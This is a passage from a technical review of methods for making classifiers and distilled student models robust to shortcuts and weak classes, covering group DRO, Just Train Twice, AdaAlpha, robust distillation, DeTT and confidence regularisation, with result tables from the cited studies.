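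Training on MNLI instead supported the method more broadly. Uncertainty sampling raised the hard-set average by 1.42 points over five runs, with gains of about 2 points on each of four sets and none on COPA-NLI. On mathematics problems, where half of the training set was replaced, average out-of-distribution accuracy rose only from 19.1% to 19.9%. Replacing more examples doesn't always help. With SNLI, doubling the number of uncertain pairs lowered hard-set accuracy back to 59.4%, although it raised standard-set accuracy to 81.1%.

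Upweighting errors also failed with an open model that can fit SNLI well. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) applied Just Train Twice to DeBERTa-large in *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI*, the first version of the same study. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.9% on SNLI, from 48.4% to 47.7% on the hard sets and from 79.5% to 78.0% on the standard sets.

A product of experts raised the hard-set average there to 54.0%, but the increase came from one set, which consists of implied entailments. Accuracy on that set rose from 45.8% to 89.8%, while average accuracy on the other five fell from 48.9% to 46.9%. The model may just have become more likely to answer "entailment".

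Generated pairs gave larger gains than selected ones, mostly on the standard sets. Stacey and colleagues had a language model write each model's replacement pairs and label each pair eight times. They kept a pair only if all eight labels agreed. Short, simple pairs raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the standard sets from 79.6% to 83.3% but lowered it on the hard sets to 58.8%. Pairs with longer premises, and hypotheses that depended on several parts of the premise, raised its accuracy on both, to 82.2% on the standard sets and 60.9% on the hard sets. On the hard sets, the longer pairs also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 65.9% to 68.7% but lowered that of Cohere's Command R from 59.5% to 58.2%.

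None of these training sets made GPT-4o-mini as accurate on the hard sets as it was before fine-tuning. With three worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning, the original model scored 64.8% on the hard sets, 83.0% on the standard sets and 85.0% on SNLI. Fine-tuning raised its SNLI score by more than 7 points but lowered its hard-set score by 5, and uncertainty sampling recovered less than a third of that loss.

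## Putting the worst-case objective into the teacher, the student or both

Distillation involves two models, so the worst-case objective can go into the teacher, the student or both. Whether the student needs it depends on how closely the student reproduces the teacher's strengths and weaknesses. Most experiments on this question treat each class as a group, so they measure accuracy on rare or difficult classes rather than reliance on a shortcut.

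### How distillation can hurt the worst classes

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, asked whether distillation helps all classes equally. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and distilled it into a student with the same architecture. The student's average accuracy was 0.42 points higher than that of a network trained on the labels alone, but its accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.60 points lower.

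The effect depends on the data. Lukasik and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They also made "long-tailed" versions by removing images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from adding distillation.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst class |
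|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.55 | +0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.93 | +3.33 |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | +1.92 | +4.40 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | +2.17 | −1.46 |

Rarity alone doesn't explain the harm, since the worst class of long-tailed CIFAR-10 gained the most. The problem also occurs outside images and neural networks. Distilling random forests (collections of decision trees) on the Adult income data raised overall accuracy by 3.10 points but lowered accuracy for Black women by 2.38.

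To find the cause, Lukasik and colleagues measured the teacher's margin on test images, which is the probability it gave the true class minus the highest probability it gave any other class. They grouped the classes of long-tailed CIFAR-100 into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. The average margin was negative on five sets, so the teacher was often confidently wrong, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher on those sets.

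Lukasik and colleagues used test images because a large teacher classifies almost all its training images correctly. This leaves a gap in the explanation, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities only on training images, where few of these errors appear. They assume that a student that imitates the teacher well on training images will also resemble it on new ones. This is plausible, but they don't test it separately.

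### Trusting the teacher less on some classes

Their remedy, AdaAlpha, gives each class its own balance between the teacher's probabilities and the true labels. For an example of class $c$, the loss has a weight of $\alpha_c$ on the teacher's probabilities and $1-\alpha_c$ on the label. If $\bar q_c$ is the average probability that the teacher gives to the true class on held-out images of class $c$, and $L$ is the number of classes, the weight is

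$$\alpha_c=\max\Big(0,\ \bar q_c-\frac{1-\bar q_c}{L-1}\Big)$$

With 100 classes, the weight $\alpha_c$ is in practice almost the same as the teacher's average probability for the true class. An average of 60% gives a weight of 0.596, and 5% gives 0.04. The weight reaches zero only when the average is 1% or less, which is no better than guessing. A teacher can get nearly every image in a class wrong and still average more than 1%, although Lukasik and colleagues describe a weight of zero as the case where the teacher is wrong on average.

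Each cell below gives average accuracy and then accuracy on the ten worst classes, in percent.

| Training of the student | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 73.3 / 52.1 | 43.2 / 2.3 | 76.4 / 23.6 |
| Plain distillation | 75.2 / 54.7 | 45.4 / 0.9 | 76.4 / 22.0 |
| AdaAlpha | 75.4 / 56.4 | 48.6 / 4.2 | 76.6 / 23.2 |

AdaAlpha improves on plain distillation in all six comparisons, but on ImageNet the worst classes still do slightly worse than with no teacher. On CIFAR-10, which isn't in the table, it is slightly less accurate than plain distillation, both on average and on the worst class.

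The choice of classes matters. When Lukasik and colleagues shuffled the weights among the classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the ten worst classes dropped from 56.6% to 53.1%. Ignoring the teacher on the hardest tenth of classes gave 55.8%, which they count as worse than AdaAlpha, although the difference is smaller than the variation they report between runs.

### Average, balanced and worst-class objectives

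AdaAlpha limits the damage from a bad teacher, but it doesn't directly minimise the loss on the worst class. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, do this, and they also change how the teacher trains. They compare three objectives. With $\pi_c$ as the share of the data in class $c$, $L_c$ as the mean loss on that class, and $m$ as the number of classes, these are

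$$L_{\text{avg}}=\sum_c \pi_c L_c,\qquad L_{\text{bal}}=\frac1m\sum_c L_c,\qquad L_{\text{rob}}=\max_c L_c$$

The first objective minimizes average loss. The second, the balanced objective, gives every class equal weight. The third, the robust objective, is group DRO with classes as the groups.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under cross-entropy, the ideal models for the three objectives differ only by a constant factor for each class. The ideal average-loss model outputs the true probability of each class given the image. The balanced model divides these probabilities by the class shares, and the robust model also multiplies them by constants $\lambda_c$, which are larger for classes with high loss. Both models then rescale their outputs to sum to 1.

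For example, suppose an image has a 50% chance of showing a cat, 30% a panda and 20% something else. If cats make up half the data and the other two classes a quarter each, dividing each probability by its class's share of the data gives 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The average-loss model therefore predicts "cat", while the balanced model predicts "panda".

For the student, the teacher's probabilities replace the labels. If $q_{i,c}$ is the teacher's probability for class $c$ on image $i$, the student's loss on that class becomes

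$$\hat L_c=\frac{\sum_{i} q_{i,c}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),c\big)}{\sum_{i} q_{i,c}}$$

An image to which the teacher gives a 30% chance of "panda" thus counts as 0.3 of a panda image. Putting $\hat L_c$ into the balanced or robust formula gives the student's version of that objective, while the standard student matches the teacher's probabilities. The teacher and student can each use any of the three objectives, so there are nine combinations.

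### The algorithm for a robust student

The robust student trains as follows:

1. Train the teacher with one of the three objectives, and record its probabilities for the training and validation images.
2. Give each class a starting weight $\lambda_c$.
3. Measure the student's error $R_c$ on each class of the validation images, using the teacher's probabilities as the labels.
4. Multiply each $\lambda_c$ by $\exp(\gamma R_c)$, where $\gamma$ is a step size, and divide the weights by their sum.
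5. Take a few gradient steps on the student, with a loss that requires a larger margin for classes with a high cost $k_c=\lambda_c/\hat\pi_c$, where $\hat\pi_c$ is the teacher's average probability for the class. Then return to step 3.

Step 4 is the group DRO update, but it uses validation errors instead of training errors because a large network can fit every training image, and its training errors then no longer show which class is hard. Wang and colleagues tested this change on group DRO without distillation, and it raised worst-class accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 from 51.6% to 59.9%.

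With $f_c$ as the student's score for class $c$, the loss in step 5 for an image of that class is

$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{\,\ln(k_c/k_j)-(f_c-f_j)}\Big)$$

If the cost of $c$ is ten times that of $j$, the score for $c$ must exceed the score for $j$ by an extra 2.3 to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues chose this form because ordinary weights lose their effect in a network that fits all its training data.

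This change seems unlikely to solve the problem completely when training uses true labels. With two classes and a large margin $s=f_c-f_j$, the loss is close to $(k_c/k_j)e^{-s}$, so the cost acts like an ordinary weight.

The teacher's probabilities give a better reason to expect the loss weights to keep affecting the student. Because these probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the student's loss reaches its minimum at finite scores. If the teacher gives an image 60% for cat and 40% for panda, doubling the loss weight on panda changes the student's best prediction to 43% cat and 57% panda, however large the student is.

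This effect is small when the teacher is very confident. If the teacher gives two classes 99.9% and 0.1%, doubling the weight on the less likely class only changes the target to 99.8% and 0.2%. Raising the temperature, a number that divides the teacher's scores before they become probabilities, strengthens the effect. A temperature of 5 turns 99.9% into about 80%. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 3 and 5.

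### Results for the combinations

The main experiments used the original and long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (200 classes), with the same architecture for teacher and student. The table gives worst-class accuracy in percent, except for long-tailed TinyImageNet, where it gives accuracy on the ten worst classes.

| Dataset | Average-loss teacher, standard student | Robust teacher alone | Robust teacher and student | Best combination |
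|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 90.9 (average-loss teacher, robust student) |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.8 | 43.4 | 27.6 | 45.3 (robust teacher, standard student) |
| TinyImageNet | 6.3 | 11.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 (both robust) |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 36.7 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 75.6 (balanced teacher, robust student) |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 0.0 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 12.5 (balanced teacher, robust student) |
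| TinyImageNet, long-tailed | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 (balanced teacher, robust student) |

Using the robust objective for both the teacher and the student worked best only on the original TinyImageNet. On the three long-tailed datasets, a balanced teacher with a robust student did best. At least one model in every best-performing pair used the robust objective.

A single network trained with the robust objective and no student (third column) gets most of the gain on long-tailed data. The best teacher-student pair adds 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and essentially nothing on TinyImageNet. Distillation is still useful for producing a smaller network. Wang and colleagues also distilled their 56-layer CIFAR networks into 32-layer students, the best of which reached 74.5% accuracy on the worst class of long-tailed CIFAR-10.

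Some of the results depend heavily on the teacher. The 36.7% for standard distillation on long-tailed CIFAR-10 comes from students of one teacher, while the same method averaged 60.1% with ten separately trained teachers. AdaAlpha scored 43.6% on this dataset in Wang and colleagues' comparison but 64.7% in Lukasik and colleagues' own experiments, perhaps partly because the teacher in the comparison happened to be a poor one.

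The robust objective usually lowers average accuracy, so Wang and colleagues also mixed it with the balanced one:

$$(1-\alpha)L_{\text{bal}}+\alpha L_{\text{rob}}$$

with a separate $\alpha$ for the teacher and the student. They chose the pair with the highest worst-class accuracy on validation data among those whose average accuracy was no lower than standard distillation's. For comparison, they took an average-loss teacher and only multiplied its class probabilities by constants chosen on the validation data, without training a student. Each cell gives average and then worst-class accuracy.

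| Dataset | Standard distillation | Chosen mixture | Rescaled teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 / 87.7 | 94.3 / 90.1 | 92.2 / 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.6 / 43.8 | 73.2 / 48.4 | 61.2 / 38.2 |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 77.4 / 60.1 | 79.0 / 75.4 | 78.3 / 74.3 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 46.0 / 0.0 | 43.9 / 14.5 | 29.9 / 10.0 |

On long-tailed CIFAR-10, rescaling the teacher does almost as well as retraining both models, which is expected if the ideal models differ only by constants. With 100 classes, there are many more constants to estimate, and rescaling lowers average accuracy far more than the mixture does.

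Wang and colleagues also had unusually many validation images of rare classes, because they took them from the standard test sets, which are balanced. For long-tailed CIFAR-10, they had about 500 validation images of a class with only about 50 training images. In practice, someone with so few training examples of a class is unlikely to have ten times as many for validation.

The method failed on full ImageNet. Every robust student had 0% accuracy on its worst class, compared with 3.2% for standard distillation and 10.7% for a robust teacher alone. Each update of the class weights used 5,000 validation images, or about five per class, so the weights were probably very noisy.

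### Why a teacher's worst-class accuracy is a poor guide

The robust teacher had the highest worst-class accuracy of the teachers on every dataset. But on CIFAR-10 and all three long-tailed datasets, the best robust student was trained with a different teacher. Wang and colleagues conclude that good worst-class accuracy is not enough to make a good teacher.

Part of the reason is that in step 3 the teacher also labels the validation images. In a second version of the algorithm, Wang and colleagues used the true labels instead. The table gives the robust student's accuracy on the worst class (or the ten worst) with each kind of validation label. The other teacher is the average-loss one for CIFAR-10 and the balanced one for the rest.

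| Dataset | Teacher's labels, other teacher | Teacher's labels, robust teacher | True labels, other teacher | True labels, robust teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 85.1 | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 75.6 | 69.2 | 75.4 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 12.5 | 10.3 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| TinyImageNet, long-tailed | 4.9 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 |

With true labels, the robust teacher's disadvantage mostly disappears on the long-tailed data and shrinks from 5.8 to 2.1 points on CIFAR-10. This teacher's probabilities seem to have been misleading mainly as a measure of which classes the student found hard. Wang and colleagues instead emphasise that the teacher's labels often work about as well as true ones, which would save the cost of labelling validation data. The teacher's labels come closest to matching true ones when the teacher is balanced. With the average-loss teacher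 on long-tailed CIFAR-10, true labels raised the robust student's worst-class accuracy from 63.9% to 73.6%.

Their theorem gives a general account. It bounds how far the student's robust loss, computed with the teacher's probabilities, can be from the true worst-class loss. Apart from a term for the limited sample size, the bound is proportional to

$$\max_c\ \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{q_c(x)}{\mathbb{E}[q_c]}-\frac{\eta_c(x)}{\pi_c}\right|$$

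where $\eta_c(x)$ is the true probability of class $c$ for image $x$. This is the calibration error. It is zero if, for each class, the teacher's probabilities are proportional to the true ones, even when they are all too high or too low.

An invented example with two classes, cats and pandas, shows why this can matter more than accuracy. The example has three equally common kinds of image, and the table gives the probability of a panda for each.

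| Kind of image | True probability | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% | 55% |
| Second | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| Third | 5% | 2.5% | 20% |

Teacher A never predicts "panda", so its worst-class accuracy is 0%. Teacher B predicts "panda" for the first two kinds, which gives it 93% accuracy on pandas and 42% on cats. But B has a calibration error of 0.79, compared with 0.18 for A, because B ranks the second kind above the first.

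Wang and colleagues prove that a student with the teacher's architecture learns, on the training images, to output the teacher's probabilities multiplied by a constant for each class. If A's student multiplies the probability of "panda" by four, it answers "panda" only for the first kind and gets 80% of pandas and 82% of cats right. Any constant large enough to make B's student answer "panda" for the first kind also makes it do so for the second, so B's student can't improve on 42%.

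The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiments. An ideal average-loss teacher has no calibration error, since it outputs the true probabilities. An ideal balanced teacher has some (0.24 in this example), because rescaling each image's probabilities to sum to 1 breaks the proportionality. By the theorem, average-loss teachers should therefore be better, yet balanced ones did better on long-tailed data, probably because average-loss training estimates rare classes badly from few examples. Wang and colleagues leave open how to train a teacher with low calibration error on every class. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so a poorly calibrated teacher can still have a robust student.

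### Copying the last layer of a robust teacher

Shortcuts pose a somewhat different problem, because the minority examples are spread across all classes. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, started with teachers that already resist the shortcut (ResNet-50 and BERT trained with group DRO) and distilled them into ResNet-18 and DistilBERT using training data without group labels.

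Ordinary distillation lost much of the teacher's robustness. On Waterbirds, the teacher reached 90.8% worst-group accuracy, but a student trained with equal weight on the teacher's probabilities and the true labels reached 67.9%. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities alone reached 84.9%. The labels are correct, but most of them match the background, so fitting them teaches the student to rely on the background.

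AdaAlpha relies more on the labels when the teacher is weak, which is compatible with this result, which suggests dropping them when the teacher is strong. The teacher deserves more weight if it handles the rare group better than a student trained on the labels would, and otherwise the labels deserve more.

Lee and Lee's method, DeTT, has three steps:

1. Train a network of the student's size by average-loss training, and list the training examples it gets wrong, as in Just Train Twice.
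2. Copy the teacher's last layer into the student and freeze it. If the sizes don't match, add a small trainable module in front of it.
3. Train the rest of the student to reproduce the input to the teacher's last layer, giving the listed examples a weight of 50.

If $\phi_T$ and $\phi_S$ are the layers below the last in the two models, step 3 minimises

$$\sum_{i}w_i\,\big\lVert\phi_S(x_i)-\phi_T(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

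The labels serve only to identify the errors in step 1. The method copies the last layer because earlier work found that retraining this layer alone can remove much of a network's reliance on a shortcut.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
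| Student, average-loss training | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Student, Just Train Twice | 80.5 | 77.8 | 60.0 | 25.2 |
| Student, group DRO with group labels | 81.1 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 47.5 |
| Distillation, teacher's probabilities only | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Copied last layer, no upweighting | 71.4 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 64.1 |
| DeTT | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |

DeTT has the highest worst-group accuracy of the students on three datasets, and only group DRO with full group labels beats it on CivilComments. Its lead on MultiNLI is hard to interpret because the baselines may not have trained properly. DistilBERT trained on the average loss reached an average accuracy of only 50.7% on MultiNLI, about 30 points below its accuracy in Du and colleagues' experiments.

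Upweighting contributes more to worst-group accuracy than the copied layer does. On Waterbirds, adding upweighting to the copied layer raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points. Ordinary distillation on the teacher's probabilities, with the same upweighting, reached 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. Both results are within about a point of DeTT, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

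This supports the earlier finding that upweighting errors works well when the errors come from a weak model and the targets come from a better teacher. Here, the errors come from a network of the student's size, and the group DRO teacher gets most of the rare groups right.

The size of the upweighting factor also matters. On Waterbirds, a factor of 5 gave 76.6%, 20 gave 84.7% and 50 gave 87.5%. On CelebA, factors of 5 and 20 were slightly worse than no upweighting. Choosing the factor requires validation data with group labels, as Lee and Lee acknowledge.

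They also tried training the student without upweighting, by matching the robust teacher's features on ImageNet photographs, which don't pair birds and backgrounds as Waterbirds does. This required no labels or list of errors, and worst-group accuracy reached 82.1% on Waterbirds and 80.6% on CelebA. Close imitation also helped in the subtask distillation experiments of 2026.

A difference in size between teacher and student can limit how much robustness passes to the student. Cheng and colleagues found that distillation transfers robustness effectively when the two models have similar numbers of parameters, and that the transfer also depends on the debiasing method and the amount of training data.

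GroupDistil gives more weight to groups with a high distillation loss, where the student matches the teacher poorly. This resembles the robust student of Wang and colleagues, but it doesn't correct the teacher. If the teacher is wrong about a group and the student copies the mistake, the distillation loss is low and the group loses weight. AGRE-KD (2024) combines several teachers and gives more weight to those whose gradients differ most from a biased model's. This can favour teachers that rely less on the shortcut, but if they all rely on it, reweighting them can't produce the right answer.

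### Weighting by the teacher's confidence

Another way to limit a teacher's errors is to rely on it less where it is unsure. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) lists filtering by confidence among the usual remedies for teacher bias, along with higher temperatures, added noise and combining several teachers, but argues that all of these still train the student to imitate the teacher. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2025) report that higher temperatures make a student treat similar inputs more alike, but also that distillation affects some classes more than others.

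A teacher's confidence can mean its probability for its own answer or for the true label. The difference matters most on minority examples. Suppose a teacher classifies three pairs of sentences with high word overlap, none of which is an entailment.

| Pair | Probability of "entailment" | Weight by confidence in own answer | Weight by probability of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher follows the shortcut | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
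| Close call | 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Teacher has learned the exception | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Weighting each pair by the teacher's confidence in its own answer leaves the teacher's worst mistake at almost full weight and nearly halves the weight of the close call, where the teacher is right. If the student gets all three pairs wrong and the method repeats each one six times, the weights become 5.4, 3.3 and 5.7. The student is then pushed harder to copy the mistake than to learn from the close call. A filter that drops everything below 80% confidence would remove the close call, so repeating it would have no effect.

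The conflict with upweighting is therefore greatest on examples that the student gets wrong and the teacher finds difficult. Reducing the weight of these examples is sensible if most have bad labels or no clear answer, but it removes the evidence against the shortcut if most are minority examples. The uncertain pairs that Stacey and colleagues chose for GPT-4o-mini were a mixture, since they helped on the hard test sets even though about a quarter had disputed labels.

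True labels help because a method can reduce the teacher's weight on an example without reducing the example's own weight. AdaAlpha does this for whole classes by shifting the weight to the label. The same could be done for each pair. On the first pair in the table, the label would get 90% of the weight and the teacher 10%, so upweighting the pair would push the student towards the right answer. This works only if the label is correct. When a student learns from text that the teacher wrote, there is usually no independent label, and the teacher's confidence can't be used to find the errors it makes confidently.

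## What the methods cost on typical data, and what label errors do to them

Most of these methods raise accuracy on hard examples and lower it on typical ones. The table shows both changes in percentage points. The results for group DRO, CVaR and Just Train Twice come from Liu and colleagues; those for minimax training from Korakakis and Vlachos; those for MiniLM from Du and colleagues; those for TinyBERT from Stacey and Rei; and those for CIFAR-100 from Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues.

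| Method | Training data and hard test | Baseline | Typical accuracy | Hard-set or worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | CelebA, worst group | Average-loss training | −2.7 | +41.7 |
| Group DRO | MultiNLI, worst group | Average-loss training | −1.0 | +9.8 |
| CVaR | CelebA, worst group | Average-loss training | −13.1 | +17.2 |
| Just Train Twice | CelebA, worst group | Average-loss training | −7.6 | +33.9 |
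| Just Train Twice | MultiNLI, worst group | Average-loss training | −3.8 | +4.7 |
| Just Train Twice | CivilComments, worst group | Average-loss training | −1.5 | +11.9 |
| Minimax training, BERT-base | MNLI, HANS | Average-loss training | −0.8 | +10.2 |
| Minimax training, BERT-base | Quora Question Pairs, PAWS | Average-loss training | −2.9 | +17.7 |
| Teacher's errors upweighted, MiniLM | MNLI, HANS | True labels only | −0.3 | +4.3 |
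| Teacher's errors upweighted, TinyBERT | SNLI, SNLI-hard | True labels only | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| Student's errors upweighted in distillation, TinyBERT | SNLI, SNLI-hard | Plain distillation | −0.1 | +5.9 |
| Mixed balanced and robust distillation | CIFAR-100, worst class | Standard distillation | −1.4 | +4.6 |

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the methods. The choice of baseline alone can change a result a lot. Compared with TinyBERT trained on true labels, the student that learned from its own upweighted errors gained 2.0 points of typical accuracy and 9.0 on SNLI-hard, so the same model can appear to lose a little typical accuracy or none, depending on the baseline. The hard tests also differ. A model can gain on HANS just by answering "entailment" less often, but it can't improve on the worst group of CelebA that way. The students range from 4.4 million to 110 million parameters,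 and only some of the experimenters tuned their methods on validation data with group labels, which improved Just Train Twice's result on CelebA by 40 points.

The two columns also cover very different numbers of examples, since blond men are 0.85% of CelebA's training images. In 1,000 typical photographs, Just Train Twice makes about 76 more errors in total than average-loss training, but about 3 fewer on blond men. That trade makes sense only if errors on the rare group matter much more than other errors, or if the group will be far more common where the model is used.

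### Where the cost comes from

Part of the accuracy these methods lose on typical data is unavoidable, because shortcuts do predict labels there. Suppose there are two equally common labels, a shortcut that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and a real cue that does so 80% of the time, with independent errors. A model that follows the shortcut is 90% accurate overall but always wrong where the shortcut fails, while a model that follows the real cue is 80% accurate in both cases.

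Combining the cues doesn't help here. They disagree on 26% of examples, and the shortcut is right on 18% and the real cue on 8%, so the most accurate rule always sides with the shortcut. Upweighting the exceptions changes which rule has the lowest weighted error:

| Factor on the exceptions | Best rule | Typical accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.25 | Follow the shortcut | 90% | 0% |
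| 2.25 to 36 | Follow the real cue | 80% | 80% |
| Above 36 | Answer the opposite of the shortcut | 10% | 100% |

The last row shows that upweighting can overcorrect. With a large enough factor, the exceptions outweigh everything else and the reversed shortcut becomes the best predictor. Liu and colleagues used factors of 50 and 100 on the image datasets without this happening, but their error sets also included many photographs that followed the shortcut, and real images contain much more information than two binary cues.

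A model too limited to fit both groups at once also does worse on one when it is trained to protect the other. In the example with ninety ones and ten zeros, fully protecting the zeros raised the mean loss from 0.09 to 0.25. Something similar happens in real networks when they lose capacity. Du and colleagues pruned BERT-base and compared its accuracy on easy and hard pairs in MNLI, counting a pair as easy if a classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets it right. The gap was 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed and 22.7 points with 85% removed, so the heavier pruning hurt accuracy more on the hard pairs. When they trained the 40% pruned model with softer targets on easy examples, its accuracy rose from 74.9% to 75.9% on the hard pairs and fell from 91.0% to 90.3% on the easy ones.

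Uneven weights also make the training data less informative. If every example's loss has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the losses are independent, their weighted mean has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$. A plain mean of $n$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 of 1,000 examples have weight 10 and the rest have weight 1, the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) is $1{,}900^2/10{,}900$, or about 331. The weighted mean is then about as noisy as a plain mean over a third of the data.

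By the same formula, Just Train Twice's weight of 100 on about 258 of the 4,795 Waterbirds photographs leaves an effective sample of about 356. On MultiNLI, a weight of 6 on 30% of the pairs leaves an effective sample 54% as large as the original. With CVaR on CelebA, only about 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs count at any moment. This may help explain why CVaR lost 13.1 points there, although those photographs change during training, so the network trains on more of them in total.

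Minimax training reweights the data more gently. Korakakis and Vlachos list weights near 1.2 for easy MNLI pairs and near 3.5 for hard ones, with a mean of 2 by construction. If every weight took one of those two values, the effective sample would be 77% of the data. Subtracting the constant of 1 from every weight would reduce it to 45%. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy on typical data that they found when they removed the constant, but probably not all of it, because removing the constant also changes how the auxiliary and the learner develop.

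More data would reduce the drop in performance caused by uneven weights, and a larger model would reduce the drop caused by limited capacity. The shortcut would still help on typical data in both cases, although a larger model may learn the real cue well enough that losing the shortcut matters less.

### Confidence regularisation

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, tried to avoid the cost by keeping every example at full weight. Their complaint about earlier methods such as the product of experts is that reducing the importance of easy examples also reduces what the model can learn from them. Confidence regularisation changes the target for those examples instead:

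1. Train a simple classifier on shortcut features only, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. Record the probability $\beta_i$ that it gives to the true label of example $i$.
2. Train BERT-base on the task in the ordinary way. This is the teacher.
3. Raise the teacher's probabilities to the power $1-\beta_i$ and rescale them to sum to 1.
4. Train a new BERT-base to match the rescaled probabilities, with cross-entropy as the loss.

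This is called self-distillation because the teacher and the student have the same architecture. Suppose the teacher gives 95%, 4% and 1% to the three labels of a pair. If the shortcut classifier gives the true label 80%, the targets become 52%, 27% and 21%. If it gives the true label only 10%, they become 93%, 5% and 2%, close to the teacher's original probabilities. Robust Model Compression later used the same scaling, with exponents that don't require knowing the shortcut.

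With a classifier built for word overlap, the student's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1% on HANS and stayed at 84.3% on MNLI. (The abstract gives the HANS gain as 7 points, but the results table gives 8.) A product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but varied about twice as much between runs. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", the student's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5%. It rose by less than a point on pairs that only share words, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

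Utama and colleagues also built a classifier for the hypothesis-only shortcut. The learned-mixin method in the table is a product-of-experts variant that adjusts how much it relies on the shortcut model.

| Method | MNLI-matched | Hard part of MNLI-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 84.3% | 76.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.6% | 78.3% |
| Product of experts | 83.5% | 79.8% |
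| Learned-mixin | 80.5% | 79.2% |

Confidence regularisation doesn't reduce accuracy on typical data here, but its gain on the hard part is only half that of the product of experts, so some trade-off remains.

The method does seem to lose some accuracy on typical paraphrase data. Korakakis and Vlachos quote its scores as 89.1% on Quora Question Pairs, 1.7 points below their own baseline, and 40.0% on PAWS, 4.0 points above it. On FEVER, the method gains 0.7 points on typical data and 5.4 on FEVER-Symmetric. These comparisons use baselines from a different paper, so differences of a point or so may not mean much.

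Utama and colleagues say that the method works best when a dataset has enough examples without the shortcut, which makes sense because those examples keep confident targets. The method has no extra settings to tune, which helps when the test set for a shortcut comes without validation data. But someone has to know the shortcut to build the first classifier. Like the smoothing in Robust Model Compression, the method can't correct a minority example that the teacher gets wrong.

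### One shortcut in place of another

A gain on HANS shows that a model relies less on word overlap, but not what it relies on instead. About half of the MultiNLI examples that contradict the overlap shortcut also fit a rule about negation, so upweighting them may just strengthen that rule.

Utama and colleagues suggested that models trained to ignore one shortcut might become biased in other ways. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, using three debiasing strategies and a set of tests designed to reveal what the models learned in place of the targeted shortcut. They found that debiasing can increase a model's reliance on shortcuts other than the targeted one.

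The same thing happens with images. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which surveys 30 studies of bias mitigation, cites a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues on image classifiers whose data contained two shortcuts, one labelled and one not. Correcting for the labelled shortcut made the models rely more on the unlabelled one than they did under average-loss training. At the same time, accuracy on images with neither shortcut moved closer to the average, so checking only those images would have suggested that the correction had worked.

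The survey also covers reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and often favour long ones. Aggressive correction for length has made recent reward models favour short answers instead, and has made them less accurate. This looks like the overcorrection in the two-cue example, where a large factor made the opposite of the shortcut the best rule.

Two further studies concern social biases and subgroups, so they are only indirect evidence about shortcuts. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four techniques to ten language models and found that reducing one kind of stereotype, such as racial or religious stereotypes, often made others worse or made the text less coherent. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* varied how subgroups were defined and found that some definitions gave worse results than no mitigation. Performance on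 one set of subgroups sometimes improved most when training used a different set. A performance gap between groups is therefore not enough reason to use those groups in group DRO.

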